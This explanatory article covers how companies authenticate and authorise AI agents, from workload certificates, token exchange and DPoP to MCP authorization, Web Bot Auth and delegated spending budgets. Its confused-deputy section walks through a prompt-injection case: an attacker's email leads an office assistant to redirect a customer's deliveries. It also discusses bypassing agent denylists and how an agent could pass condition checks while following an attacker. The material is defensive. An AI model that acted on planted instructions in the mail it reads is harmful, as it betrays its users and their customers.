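When a machine starts, its helper gets the machine's identity document from Amazon and sends it to the server. The server checks the document with Amazon, then gives the helper a certificate of its own and the entries for programs that may run on that machine. On a machine outside the cloud, the helper can use a key held in a security chip or a single-use code from an administrator.

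The office assistant then starts and asks the helper for its identity, without presenting a password. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling, looks up the account and file it is running from, and compares them with the registration entry. If they match, the assistant receives a private key and a certificate, which is a signed document linking its identifier to the matching public key. The helper creates the private key itself and the server only signs the certificate, so the private key never has to cross the network.

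Attestation can distinguish agents only by the properties that the registration entry checks. The office assistant and the invoicing agent may run the same program under the same operating system account and differ only in their written instructions. If the entry checks only the program and the account, both agents get the same identity and the company again can't tell them apart. On a developer's laptop, an entry that checks only the account would give malware running under that account the same identity as the coding agent.

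### A token that names both Maria and the agent

The certificate identifies the assistant but not the person it works for. To change an address for Maria, the assistant sends the company's identity provider two tokens and asks for a new one in exchange. One token comes from Maria's login and represents her, and the other represents the assistant. The request also specifies the database and the permission the assistant needs. This process uses an OAuth extension called token exchange, which Jones, Nadalin and colleagues define in *RFC 8693*.

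The identity provider checks both tokens. Maria's may include a field naming the program that is allowed to act for her, which the identity provider can compare with the assistant's identifier. It then issues a token like this one, simplified here:

```
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "customer-database",
  "sub": "maria",
  "act": { "sub": "office-assistant" },
  "scope": "change-address",
  "exp": "10:19",
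  "cnf": { "jkt": "fingerprint of the assistant's public key" }
}
```

The company's identity provider issued this token, and only the customer database should accept it. The subject ("sub") is Maria, whose authority the request relies on. The actor ("act") is the office assistant, which is making the request. The token permits address changes until 10:19, and its last line ties it to the assistant's key.

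When the request arrives at 10:14, the database can check whether Maria may change this address and whether the assistant may do so for her. Its log can record that the office assistant changed the address of customer 4417 on Maria's behalf. The token doesn't show whether she asked for the change, which email the assistant had read or what instructions it was following.

Token exchange can also produce impersonation. If the assistant sends only Maria's token, the new token names only Maria, and the database can't distinguish the assistant from her. So a company that uses token exchange may have no better records than one that shares passwords.

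If the assistant passes the task to a research agent, the identity provider can nest one actor inside another so that the token lists both. But under the standard, the database must decide based on the subject and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information only, so it can't refuse a request because of an agent further back in the chain. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, adds that existing standards don't define a consistent way to represent actors across different kinds of token, so two products may record the same chain differently.

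If the company cancels Maria's original token at 10:15, the assistant's new token will normally keep working until it expires at 10:19, because token exchange has no general way to pass on a cancellation.

### Tying the token to a key

The last line of the token is there to stop a thief from using a copy. It belongs to DPoP, the proof-of-possession standard that Fett, Campbell and colleagues define in *RFC 9449*. The procedure has four steps:

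1. The assistant creates a key pair and keeps the private key. When it requests the token, it includes a short signed statement, called a proof, that contains the public key.
2. The identity provider checks the signature and puts a fingerprint of the public key (a hash that identifies it) in the token.
3. For each request to the database, the assistant signs a new proof. This covers the type of request, the address it is calling, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token.
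4. The database checks the signature, then checks that the public key in the proof matches the fingerprint in the token. It compares the other details with the request it received and refuses the request if anything is wrong.

A thief who has only the token can sign a proof with their own key pair, but they fail at the last step because their public key won't match the fingerprint. If they have also captured one of the assistant's proofs, they can at most send the same type of request to the same address for the seconds or minutes that the database accepts that proof. If the database records the proofs' unique numbers, it will refuse those repeated requests too.

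This protection depends on the database making the checks. Fett and colleagues expect that a service unaware of DPoP would accept the token as an ordinary bearer token. If the company upgrades its identity provider but not an older service, a thief can still use a copied token at that service.

The proof also doesn't cover the body of the request, which contains the customer's new address. The encrypted connection normally protects the body, but many companies end that connection at a proxy in front of the database. An intruder who controls the proxy could substitute another address, and the proof would still be valid. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes a different method that also signs a digest of the body.

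An intruder who can make the assistant's machine sign requests can also make it sign proofs dated in the future, then copy them for use elsewhere. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who prepares proofs on a work computer and later uses them on another machine, beyond the bank's audit controls. The database can prevent this by supplying an unpredictable value that each new proof must include. Without that value, short-lived tokens still help, because each proof works only with the token whose hash it contains.

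### What a shorter lifetime changes

SecureW2's *Workload Identity*, a vendor's guide, gives SPIFFE's default lifetimes as one hour for certificates and five minutes for tokens. Google's certificates for agents last 24 hours. The table compares how long a thief could use each credential if it was stolen just after being issued and never revoked. To use a certificate, the thief would also need its private key.

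| Stolen credential | Longest use | Compared with five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute token | 5 minutes | 1 |
| SPIFFE certificate and key | 1 hour | 12 times |
| Google agent certificate and key | 24 hours | 288 times |
| 90-day token | 129,600 minutes | 25,920 times |

Short lifetimes work best against thieves who collect credentials to use or sell later, because most of the credentials in a stolen batch would expire before anyone bought them. Short lifetimes are much less effective against someone who acts at once. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so a credential that lasts five minutes still allows ample time for serious damage.

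Five-minute tokens also make the company more dependent on its identity provider. An agent that runs continuously for 90 days needs 25,920 of them instead of one 90-day token. If the identity provider stops working, every agent loses access within five minutes.

*AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards* (Artis, 2026) proposes issuing a separate identity and token for each task. The program that starts an agent requests the permissions for that task, and a central service checks that they don't exceed the maximum the application may grant. The token lasts five minutes by default. The agent can extend it for a limited time but can't add permissions.

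To show the benefit, Artis imagines 100 agents that work on two-minute tasks with 15-minute tokens, and calculates that the tokens stay valid for a total of 21,666 hours a day after their tasks end. This assumes that each agent does 1,000 tasks a day, but an agent working on one task at a time can finish only 720 in 24 hours. At 720 tasks, the total falls to 15,600 hours, and five-minute tokens would reduce it to 3,600. The total reaches Artis's "near zero" only if the service cancels each token as soon as its task ends.

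### A broker that makes the call

Many services accept only an API key, which can't include an actor's name or a fingerprint. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys "an antipattern for agent identity". Maria's company can't make every outside service replace them, but it can put a broker between the agent and the service. The agent proves its identity to the broker and describes the action it wants. If the broker allows the action, it adds the API key, calls the service and returns the result, so the agent never has the key.

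This arrangement satisfies Kasselman and colleagues' rule that no agent's language model may have access to credentials. An attacker who plants text in an email can't persuade an agent to reveal a key it doesn't have. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a stricter version called SUDP, in which the user approves a standardised description of one operation and the broker carries out only the operation that matches it.

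The agent must have no way around the broker. An old copy of the API key left in a file, as at PocketOS, would give it one. The address rule that protected Okta from the Drift thieves would also help. If the service accepts the key only from the broker's network address, a copy left on the agent's machine won't work there.

The outside service still receives one key for all the agents, so the company has to match the service's log against the broker's to tell which agent made a request. A broker also keeps many valuable keys in one place, as Drift did, but here the company that owns the keys can guard them itself.

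Some products that store credentials for agents give the agent the credential instead of making the API call for it. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Identity overview*, an agent can use Google's auth manager to retrieve an API key or a user's token, which the agent could then leak. When a company combines the auth manager with Google's Agent Gateway and Gemini Enterprise, the auth manager encrypts users' credentials and only the gateway decrypts them, so the agent doesn't get the original credentials.

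### What Google and Microsoft offer

Google bases its agent identities on SPIFFE. It gives each deployed agent an identifier and a certificate, and renews the certificate automatically. Tokens for Google's own services work only with that certificate. When the agent connects to such a service directly, both sides present certificates, so the service can check that the token and the agent's certificate belong together. This check doesn't work past a gateway, because the agent's connection ends there, so Google uses DPoP for the rest of the route.

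Google's standard programming libraries request these protected tokens by default when a certificate is present, according to Google Cloud's *Authenticate your AI agents*. This default may do more for adoption than any improvement in the cryptography, since engineers shared keys because it was easy. The same instructions include an example program that reads its private key from a file. An agent that can run commands in that environment may be able to read the file too, which would break the rule about keeping credentials from the model.

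When an agent acts for a user, Google's logs show both identities. If an administrator deletes an agent, its permissions stay listed until someone removes them. A new agent with the same name doesn't inherit them, because it gets a new identifier. This is safer than leaving working credentials behind, as the abandoned pilots did.

In Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, by contrast, an agent identity has no credentials of its own. Microsoft attaches them to a blueprint, a template from which a company creates agents, and the blueprint obtains tokens for all of those agents. Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users* (2026) dates the product's general release to 1 May 2026.

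An agent can therefore have its own name without having its own key. If Maria's company created all ten agents from one blueprint, it could tell them apart in its logs, but a thief with the blueprint's credentials could presumably obtain tokens for all ten, just as if they shared one key. The company could avoid this by making a separate blueprint for each agent, but that would require more administration.

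A separate identity doesn't guarantee narrow permissions either. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) describes a test in which agent identities could receive powerful roles in Microsoft's Azure cloud, including Owner, which gives full control over the resources it covers. Microsoft blocks some permissions for agents, but the tester found no such limits on Azure roles.

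There is little good evidence on how many companies use these systems, apart from the Cloud Security Alliance's survey figure for workload identities. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million software identities in companies, which found 144 for every human one. That ratio suggests how much work is involved, but not how much of it companies have done. The tools are spreading, though. HashiCorp's Vault, a product for storing secrets, added SPIFFE logins in version 1.21.

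Google's overview doesn't say how much delay these checks add. An ordinary server can make a signature in well under a millisecond, so the extra trips to the identity provider probably take longer. An agent can reuse a five-minute token for many requests, which spreads that delay across them. DPoP adds another trip whenever a service rejects a proof and requires one with a fresh value.

### The confused deputy

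The strongest objection to this design is that it identifies a program without showing what the program will do. Otsuka and colleagues write that workload identity "authenticates the container and not the content". An agent that has followed planted instructions still runs on the right machine and has the right key.

Computer scientists call a program in this position a confused deputy. Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with a case from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translated customers' code, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so it had permission to write there. The same directory held the billing records. A customer named the billing file as the destination for some of the compiler's output. The customer wasn't allowed to change that file, but the compiler was, and it overwrote the records.

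Maria's assistant can be misled in the same way. An attacker who can't log in to the customer database can still email Maria that customer 4417 has moved, giving the attacker's own address as the new one. The assistant reads the email, obtains a genuine token and signs a request to change the address. The database accepts the request because the token and signature are valid, and the next delivery of kitchen equipment goes to the attacker. The log correctly shows that the assistant changed the address for Maria.

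The assistant's own key and narrow token don't prevent the false delivery, but they do limit the damage and help investigators know which agent's reading to examine.

Hardy's remedy was for a request to carry its own authority. The customer would have had to give the compiler the right to write to the file along with its name, and the customer didn't have that right to give. This is difficult to apply to a language model, which receives Maria's instructions and the attacker's email as text in the same context. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that may influence a decision from a source that may authorise one. An email can supply the new address, but it shouldn't be able to approve the change.

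### Narrow permissions and checks on each action

Defenders of agent identities reply that a key is only the first layer of protection. The company can also give the assistant a token that works only for customer 4417, so the attacker's email can't affect anyone else. But if the assistant chooses that limit itself, by requesting the token after reading the email, the attacker can influence which customer it names. The service in Artis's design would catch the request only if it exceeded the application's overall maximum.

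A safer way is to set the limits before the agent reads anything untrusted. Zhou and Zhang describe Conseca, a system that derives these limits only from context the operator has marked as trusted. But an agent often discovers what it needs partway through a task. Limits that are too tight will stop useful work and tempt engineers to loosen them. Kasselman and colleagues expect a planning step to turn a task written in ordinary language into a list of permissions, but they treat the method as out of scope. Their draft has since become a working document of the IETF's group on workload identity, so others may still specify a method.

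The company can also check each action just before it happens. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers on such controls. In one of them, a system called Open Agent Passport checked every tool call against a strict policy, and attackers' success rate fell from 74.6% to 0%. This result assumes that nobody has compromised the system doing the checking, and it doesn't measure how often companies write policies that effective.

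Rules in actual use look much weaker. Another paper in Rashidi's review tested 1,709 denylists collected from GitHub. A denylist names the commands an agent may not run, and between 69.0% and 98.6% were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. Whoever writes one has to anticipate every way of doing something harmful, and a language model is good at finding alternatives. A list of permitted actions is safer, but writing it requires knowing in advance what the agent will need. Rashidi points out that every enforcement method in the review assumes the policy is correct.

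A check can also depend on where information came from. ToolFence, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, traces the source of sensitive values in a request. Maria's company could use this tracing to refuse any new address that comes from an email. That would stop the attacker, but it would also block customers who have really moved, whose emails the assistant is supposed to handle. A more practical rule would hold the change until someone confirms it using the phone number already on file.

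An employee reading the same email would have to make that judgment too. Even with a better key or a better model, the email alone isn't enough to confirm that customer 4417 has moved. But the assistant could process hundreds of false requests before anyone noticed, so a limit of, say, ten changes an hour would be sensible. Zhou and Zhang describe a system that enforces this kind of cumulative limit and also rejects forbidden combinations of individually harmless actions.

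A permission may stay valid after the part of the task it was granted for is finished, and the agent can then use it for something else. PORTICO, a system Rashidi also reviews, withdraws each permission as soon as its subtask ends. Queued actions need a second check when they run, because Maria may have withdrawn her approval in the meantime.

### Changing the signature algorithm

All these certificates, tokens and proofs rely on signature algorithms. With the algorithms in common use today, a large enough quantum computer could calculate a private key from its public key. Security agencies therefore advise companies to replace them with post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist such computers.

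The new signatures are much larger. With ES256, the algorithm in Fett and colleagues' examples, a signature and a public key take 64 bytes each. With the smallest version of ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum standards, a signature takes 2,420 bytes and a public key 1,312. Each DPoP request carries a signature in the token, another in the proof, and the public key, so their combined size grows from 192 bytes to 6,152, about 32 times as much. Encoding them as text adds at least a third, for a total of more than 8,000 characters. Some web servers reject requests with more than about 8 kilobytes of headers unless an administrator raises the limit, so a company's agents could stop working after the change.

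Short-lived credentials also make the move to a new algorithm easier. Once the software supports it, each agent gets a new key at its next renewal, within an hour on SPIFFE's default settings. Old signatures also soon stop mattering, because forging a token that expired years ago gains an attacker nothing. Static API keys are more exposed, because an attacker who records encrypted traffic today may be able to decrypt it later, and a key found in it could still work.

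The few keys that everything else depends on are slower to replace. The SPIRE server's new root certificate has to reach every machine, and older hardware security modules may not support the new algorithms. These keys should still come first, because an attacker who could calculate the identity provider's private key from its public key could sign tokens for every user, as Storm-0558 did with a stolen key.

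DPoP lets each service list the algorithms it accepts, so a service can accept both old and new ones while engineers upgrade the agents. But an attacker who can break the old algorithm can still get in until the service stops accepting it.

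## Recognising agents between companies and on the open web

A service outside Maria's company can check her assistant's signature only if it knows which public key to trust and who is responsible for it. Her company's identity provider can confirm the assistant's identity to services the company already deals with. On the open web, the agent's operator can publish a key under its own domain name. Two agents with no such connection can exchange signed credentials from someone they both trust.

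### One request between two companies

Suppose an outside vendor supplies the office assistant and a different company hosts the customer database. Maria logs in to both through her company's identity provider, but under ordinary OAuth the assistant still has to send her to the database provider's consent screen before it can change an address. The two vendors then have a direct connection that isn't visible to the identity provider.

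Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, propose routing this connection through the identity provider. (A JWT is a signed text in the same format as Maria's ID token.) The assistant's request would go like this:

1. Maria logs in to the assistant, which receives an ID token about her, as in any OpenID Connect login.
2. The assistant sends the token to the identity provider and asks to exchange it for access to the customer database. The identity provider checks whether the company lets this assistant act for Maria there, then returns a signed grant.
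3. The assistant presents the grant to the database provider's authorisation server, along with its own credential for that server. The server checks the signature, and confirms that the grant is meant for it and names this application.
4. The server issues an access token, and the assistant uses it to change the address.

Maria sees no consent screen at the database provider, because an administrator has already decided which applications may connect. This would help in a case like Vercel's, where one employee clicked "Allow All", but only if the company also stopped employees from granting access through the old consent screen.

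The database provider relies on the same identity provider that it uses when Maria logs in herself. It can't accept her ID token from the assistant, because the token's audience is the assistant. The grant is instead issued for the database provider's server, and it can list the permissions the company approves. The provider may still refuse the request or allow fewer permissions.

The company also gains a central place to cut off an application. After the Drift thefts, each service had to cancel its tokens separately. Under this proposal, the database provider shouldn't issue a refresh token, so the assistant has to return to the identity provider for a new grant. But access tokens already in use keep working. In the draft's AI agent example, the grant lasts five minutes but the access token lasts 24 hours. If the company withdrew its permission just after the agent got that token, the agent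 could keep working until the next day.

The weakest point for recognising agents is that the grant names Maria and the application but not necessarily the agent. If the vendor runs ten agents inside one application, the database provider may see only one client. The format has an optional field for the agent, but Parecki and colleagues leave the rules for checking it to later extensions. They warn that without those rules, an application could combine a genuine user's token with an unrelated agent's token and overstate what that agent may do. Proof of possession is also optional, so the access token may be a plain bearer token.

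The arrangement also works only where both applications already trust the same identity provider. That suits Maria's company and its regular suppliers, but doesn't help when an unknown agent contacts her. The draft of 21 May 2026 was still a working document of the IETF's OAuth group, though several companies had started building on it.

### Authorisation in the Model Context Protocol

Much of that work concerns MCP, the standard for connecting agents to tools. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), from the July version of the standard, uses OAuth for connectors that an agent reaches over the web. If the agent's program calls a protected connector without a token, the connector rejects the request and directs the program to an authorisation server. The user normally approves the access in a browser, and the program then sends the token with every request.

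The program has to specify which connector the token is for. The connector must reject tokens meant for anything else and must not pass a token on to another service. These rules stop a malicious connector from using Maria's token at a legitimate one, but they still let a connector use the same API key for every caller when it calls a database.

In its list of changes for July, Model Context Protocol (2026) also forbids programs from reusing a credential from one authorisation server at another. Otherwise a dishonest server could collect credentials that work elsewhere.

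Programs need to register with an authorisation server before they ask for a token. MCP previously relied on letting any program register itself, which South criticised for creating many anonymous clients. The July version keeps that method only for older servers. The preferred replacement identifies a program by a web address where its maker publishes a description of it. The authorisation server can then at least tell who controls the domain.

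Authorisation is still optional in MCP. Connectors that run on the user's computer and exchange messages directly with the agent's program should take their credentials from the environment instead of using MCP's authorisation process. The attacker in the Vercel breach found customers' secrets in environment variables. MCP's ordinary tokens are bearer tokens, which can be used by anyone who obtains them.

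The repeated consent screens drew complaints. SpruceID, which makes digital identity software, told NIST in April that involving a person in a new OAuth connection for each agent interaction created unnecessary overhead (*Comments on Concept Paper*, 2026). *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) announced on 18 June that an MCP extension to address this was stable, with Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta among its adopters.

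The extension uses the identity provider as Parecki and colleagues propose. Anthropic says its model Claude presents the identity provider's signed assertion to the connector's authorisation server and gets an access token in a single request, without a browser. Atlassian, which makes project management software, has offered the feature in a private beta. Atlassian checks the assertion, then issues its own token with a limited scope. Employees no longer have to click through prompts they may not read, but a careless administrator can now give an agent access to everyone's data at once.

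### Signing requests to websites

When Maria shops privately, her employer's identity provider has no relationship with the shop. Web Bot Auth relies on the agent operator's domain name instead. The first drafts, which Meunier (2025) announced in May 2025, build on an existing standard for signing web requests.

The operator creates a key pair and publishes the public key in a directory at a fixed location on its own website. With each request, the agent sends a header called Signature-Agent, which tells the shop where to find that directory, and a signature. The early drafts had the agent sign details like these:

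| Signed detail | Example | What the shop checks |
|---|---|---|
| Website | The shop's domain | The signature is for this shop |
| Signature-Agent | The operator's domain | The public key comes from this operator's directory |
| Key identifier | A fingerprint of the public key | The directory lists a matching key |
| Creation and expiry times | 10:14 and 10:15 | The signature is current |
| Purpose | Web Bot Auth | The operator didn't make the signature for some other use |
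| Nonce, if included | A random number | The shop hasn't seen it before |

A program that only copies a known agent's user-agent string fails this check because it can't produce the signature. But the signature doesn't have to cover the page address or the contents of the request. Someone who captured it could attach it to a different request to the same shop until it expired, unless the shop kept track of nonces. The encrypted connection between agent and shop makes the signature hard to capture.

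The shop would recognise Maria by her session cookie and the operator by its signature, so it would have the two names that were missing in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity. Like other signatures, the operator's wouldn't show whether Maria asked for the purchase.

Some agents, such as Perplexity's, run in the user's own browser. If the operator put its private key in every copy of the browser, any user could extract it and sign requests as the operator. The operator would instead have to sign each request on its own servers or give each browser a separate key that the operator could revoke.

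OpenAI signs the web requests that ChatGPT's agent makes. Cloudflare and Akamai, which carry and filter traffic for many websites, can verify such signatures, and so can Amazon's cloud service. The standard for such signatures is unfinished. According to the blog post *web-bot-auth*, the IETF group was due to submit its specifications for approval by the end of April 2026, but the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026) was still a draft in September.

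### Who decides which agents get in

A valid signature identifies the operator, but someone still has to decide whether to admit its agents. Few small websites will assess thousands of operators themselves, so most will probably leave the decision to the company that filters their traffic. Cloudflare alone serves about a fifth of all websites, and a new agent maker could lose access to them if Cloudflare turned away unknown agents by default.

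Some of these companies also compete with the agents they would judge. Meunier and Major (2026) wrote an earlier version of the design, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture*, while at Cloudflare and Google, and Google has its own agents.

Supporters can reply that the design doesn't require anyone's approval. Any operator with a domain can publish a key, and any website can check it without going through a network company. The engineers who planned the IETF group's work wanted to avoid new "choke points" and to pay particular attention to barriers facing new agents and websites. South makes the stronger argument that protecting the open web from lockdown will require a reliable way to authenticate agents. A website that can't tell a well-behaved agent from an abusive one may block both.

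That is a good reason to have signatures, but it doesn't remove the concern about gatekeepers. Their power would come from default settings, which most website owners never change. A technical standard has little effect on those settings. Network companies could reduce the risk by publishing their reasons for refusing an operator, hearing appeals and letting each website overrule their decisions.

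Websites could also decide for themselves more easily if they knew more about each operator. IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) describes a file in which an operator publishes its identity, its purpose, its keys and how many requests to expect. Because the operator writes this file, a website should treat its contents as unverified claims. A website can easily compare the expected number of requests with the actual traffic, but the purpose is much harder to check.

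### Credentials that an agent carries

Some designers want agents to recognise each other without a shared identity provider or a network company between them. A decentralised identifier (DID) is one that its owner creates and controls with a private key. Anyone can look up the matching public key, often on a blockchain, a shared record that no single company runs. A verifiable credential is a signed statement about a DID's owner, for example that a named company operates the agent.

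Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built and tested a system of this kind in *AgentDID*. The person or company in charge of an agent, called the controller, creates two key pairs. The controller keeps one for administration and gives the other to the agent for everyday signing, so someone who steals the agent's key can't use it to change the registration. The controller then registers the agent's identifier and both public keys on the Ethereum blockchain.

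The agent next asks issuers for credentials. An issuer might confirm who operates the agent, look for a hidden watermark in its text to identify its model, test its tools and record its score on a benchmark. To check the agent, another agent sends it a random number, which the first agent signs together with its credentials. The checking agent looks up the public key, verifies the signatures, and confirms that the credentials are current, belong to the first agent and come from issuers on its list of trusted issuers.

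Xu and colleagues add two checks of the agent's current condition. In the first, a probe task, the agent summarises a text and uses tools to find the date and calculate a hash within a time limit. In the second, both agents calculate a hash of their shared conversation to see whether either has lost part of it.

| Step | Measured result |
|---|---|
| Registration | 15.37 seconds and an estimated $0.88 |
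| Identity check | About 6.5 seconds |
| Probe task | About the same as the identity check |
| Conversation check | Less than 1 second |
| Complete exchange after registration | About 13.5 seconds |

The complete exchange took about as long with 50 pairs of agents as with one, so the system went from finishing 0.07 checks per second with one pair to 3.25 with 50. That is encouraging, but 50 pairs is a small test for a system meant to serve millions of agents. The researchers also ran it on an Ethereum test network and estimated the cost from average prices on the main network.

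A 13.5-second identity check is acceptable before two agents start an hour of work together, but not before each of several hundred short requests. The agents spend most of that time waiting for the blockchain. An agent can save time by reusing the results of earlier lookups, but it then risks accepting a key that its owner has just replaced.

The checks of an agent's condition are weaker than the formal security proof suggests, because they are better at detecting a broken agent than a dishonest one. An agent could pass the probe task by forwarding it to a more capable agent. It could also compute the correct conversation hash from a saved transcript while its model followed an attacker's instructions, then sign the result with its own key.

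### Who vouches for a new key

A new key proves only that its holder can sign with it. In the system that Xu and colleagues call "trustless", each agent needs a list of trusted issuers, and the security proof assumes that issuers behave correctly. An agent that accepts any issuer will accept one that an attacker has just set up. If agents accept only a few well-known issuers, those issuers become gatekeepers much like the network companies.

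Registration fees do little to prevent Sybil attacks, in which one operator creates many identities. At $0.88 each, a thousand identities cost $880. Agent owners on Moltbook had an average of 88 agents each, which would have cost about $77 per owner. That might have discouraged people who registered agents for fun, but not a fraudster who expected to earn thousands of dollars.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different framework, which assumes that an attacker can register valid identifiers and copy models at almost no cost. It combines four kinds of evidence: a fingerprint of the model, a record of the agent's behaviour, a decentralised identifier, and a signed, time-limited delegation from a responsible person. The behavioural record is meant to catch an operator who builds a good reputation with one model and then secretly replaces it. The framework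 also calls for collateral tied to the agent's actions, so that someone has money at stake.

The delegation helps most against mass registration. If a thousand agents trace back to one person, a service can apply a single limit to all of them. But Ramil and colleagues let people identify themselves through existing methods, including simple decentralised identifiers, and one person can create many of those too. The limit works only if someone has checked that each identifier belongs to a different person or company, which takes more effort than creating a key.

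SpruceID similarly recommends that every agent's credentials trace back to a legally responsible person or organisation. It separates a lasting identity, which helps investigators work out who was responsible, from temporary permissions for each task. A shop that receives an order from an unfamiliar agent then needs to know who will answer for the order and how much the agent may spend.

### Splitting $100 between agents

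Suppose Maria lets agent A spend $100 on office supplies. A passes $40 to agent B for paper and $40 to agent C for ink, and plans to spend the remaining $20 itself. Each agent has its own key pair. Maria signs A's credential, and A signs the credentials for B and C.

| Field | A's credential | B's credential | C's credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed by | Maria | A | A |
| Belongs to | A's public key | B's public key | C's public key |
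| Based on | Maria's own authority | Maria's grant to A | Maria's grant to A |
| Spending limit | $100 in total | $40 in total | $40 in total |
| Purpose | Office supplies | Paper | Ink |
| Expires | 18:00 | 17:00 | 17:00 |
| May pass authority on | Yes, one step | No | No |
| Balance and cancellation | Maria's payment provider | Maria's payment provider | Maria's payment provider |

*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines et al., 2026) describes a commercial system by ChainIT that records similar terms. The system also specifies a limit for each transaction, which sellers the agent may pay, and when a person must approve a payment.

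When B orders paper, it signs the order and sends it to the shop with its own credential and A's. The shop checks Maria's signature on A's credential. It then uses the public key in A's credential to check A's signature on B's credential, and the key in B's credential to check B's signature on the order. It also confirms that A was allowed to delegate and that B's limit, purpose and expiry time are within A's. Zhou and Zhang describe tokens that enforce this narrowing cryptographically, so an agent can add restrictions before passing a token on but can't remove any.

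These checks don't stop overspending. B could show the same credential to two shops and spend $40 at each. A could also sign another $40 credential for an agent D. Each of the three $40 credentials would be within the $100 limit, but together they would allow $120 of spending.

Someone therefore has to keep count. In this example, shops ask Maria's payment provider to approve every purchase, and the provider counts it against both the agent's own limit and Maria's $100:

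| Event | Left for B | Left for C | Left of Maria's $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $40 | $40 | $100 |
| B spends $30 | $10 | $40 | $70 |
| C spends $40 | $10 | $0 | $30 |
| A spends $25 | $10 | $0 | $5 |
| B tries to spend $10 | Refused | $0 | $5 |

B had enough left under its own limit, but A had spent $5 more than it meant to keep. The provider protected Maria by refusing B's order. If A wanted to guarantee B the full $40, the provider would have to set that money aside as soon as A delegated it. That can leave part of the budget unused, because B couldn't buy $45 worth of paper even if C needed only $20 for ink.

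### A shared tally

A might not know in advance whether paper or ink will cost more, so it could let B and C both draw on the same $100. If each agent counted only its own spending, they could spend $200 between them.

Even a shared count can fail if both agents check it at the same moment. B and C each see $100 available and each spend $70, for a total of $140. Blackburn and colleagues describe the same fault in ordinary payment systems, where two simultaneous requests can read the same balance. In their remedy, the system checks the balance and reserves the money in one indivisible step before it authorises the payment. If B's request for $70 comes first, $30 is left and C's request fails.

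If B's purchase fails, the provider also has to release the $70 so that C can use it. If the connection breaks and the provider doesn't know whether the shop took the money, it should keep the $70 reserved until it finds out. A retry needs the same order number so that the provider doesn't count the purchase twice.

Zhou and Zhang describe a system called Bounded Agents that keeps a budget for a whole session. Its guarantee about combined actions depends on the system deciding on requests one at a time. Agents can carry their credentials anywhere, but a shared budget needs one authoritative count, and purchases stop when the service that keeps the count is unavailable.

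### Cancelling a grant

At 15:00, Maria learns that A has been ordering the wrong ink, and she cancels its grant. B's and C's credentials still have valid signatures and don't expire until 17:00, so a shop that checks only B's credential would accept another order. To respect Maria's decision, the shop has to check whether anyone has cancelled any link between Maria and B.

For purchases, Maria's grant is easiest to cancel at the payment provider, which can immediately refuse every request that depends on the grant. Permission to read documents may have no such common checkpoint. One option is to issue credentials that last ten minutes and never let B's outlast A's. If Maria stops renewing A's credential, B loses access within ten minutes, even if nobody can reach B.

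Another option is a status list, in which the issuer publishes one bit for each credential and changes the bit when it cancels that credential. The service downloads the list and checks the credential's bit. A service may keep its copy for a while, so a cancelled credential can still work until the next download. Blackburn and colleagues would accept a recent copy for low-risk transactions but require a live check for riskier ones.

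A cancellation shouldn't remove more authority than the user intended. If A cancels only B's $40, C should be able to continue. C might also work for Maria's colleague Tom, and losing Maria's grant shouldn't affect what it does for him. Zhou and Zhang report that the VERA system handles this by recording delegations as a network. When someone cancels one connection, a shared agent keeps its access if another independent route authorises it. C must still stop spending Maria's money, so each request has to show whose authority it uses.

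Cancellation can't recover what an agent has already bought or copied. The payment provider can release reservations for unfinished orders, but Maria has to return the wrong ink in the usual way.

### The privacy cost of traceable agents

If Maria's agent uses the same identifier at every shop, the shops can combine their records to learn what she buys and when. B's chain of credentials also shows that B works for A and that A works for Maria. A paper shop needs to know that B may spend $40, but it doesn't need a list of Maria's other agents.

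The services that make delegation safer collect even more information. The payment provider learns about every purchase by all three agents. An identity provider that issues grants between companies learns which outside applications each employee's agents use. A company may want that record for security, but it could also use it to monitor its staff. On a public blockchain, anyone can see when an agent registered or when its owner changed the agent's key, and nobody can delete the record.

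Xu and colleagues acknowledge that repeated checks can reveal sensitive patterns in an agent's work, and leave this problem to future research. Parecki and colleagues recommend that a grant include the user's email address, the database provider's identifier for the user, or both. The provider's identifier is better for privacy, because people usually use the same email address for every service.

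With Web Bot Auth, a large operator can sign for millions of customers with one key, which reveals little about any of them. But someone who runs a private agent under a personal domain would sign every visit with a key that can be linked to them. People who avoid large operators, perhaps for privacy, could therefore be easier to track.

SpruceID supports pairwise identifiers, which give an agent a different identifier for each service, and credentials that disclose only the necessary details. A shop might learn that an agent has a verified owner without learning the owner's name. Status lists also protect privacy, because a service that downloads the whole list doesn't tell the issuer which credential it is checking. W3C, which sets many web standards, requires at least 131,072 entries in its version, so one download reveals very little.

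But pairwise identifiers make mass registration harder to detect if an agent can appear under a new identifier at any time. A trusted issuer could verify each owner once, then give that owner one permanent identifier for each shop. A shop could then limit each owner to, say, five agents, two shops couldn't match their customers by identifier, and a court could order the issuer to name the owner after a fraud. However, the issuer would hold records linking every identifier to a person, and a thief who copied them could remove this privacy for everyone at once.
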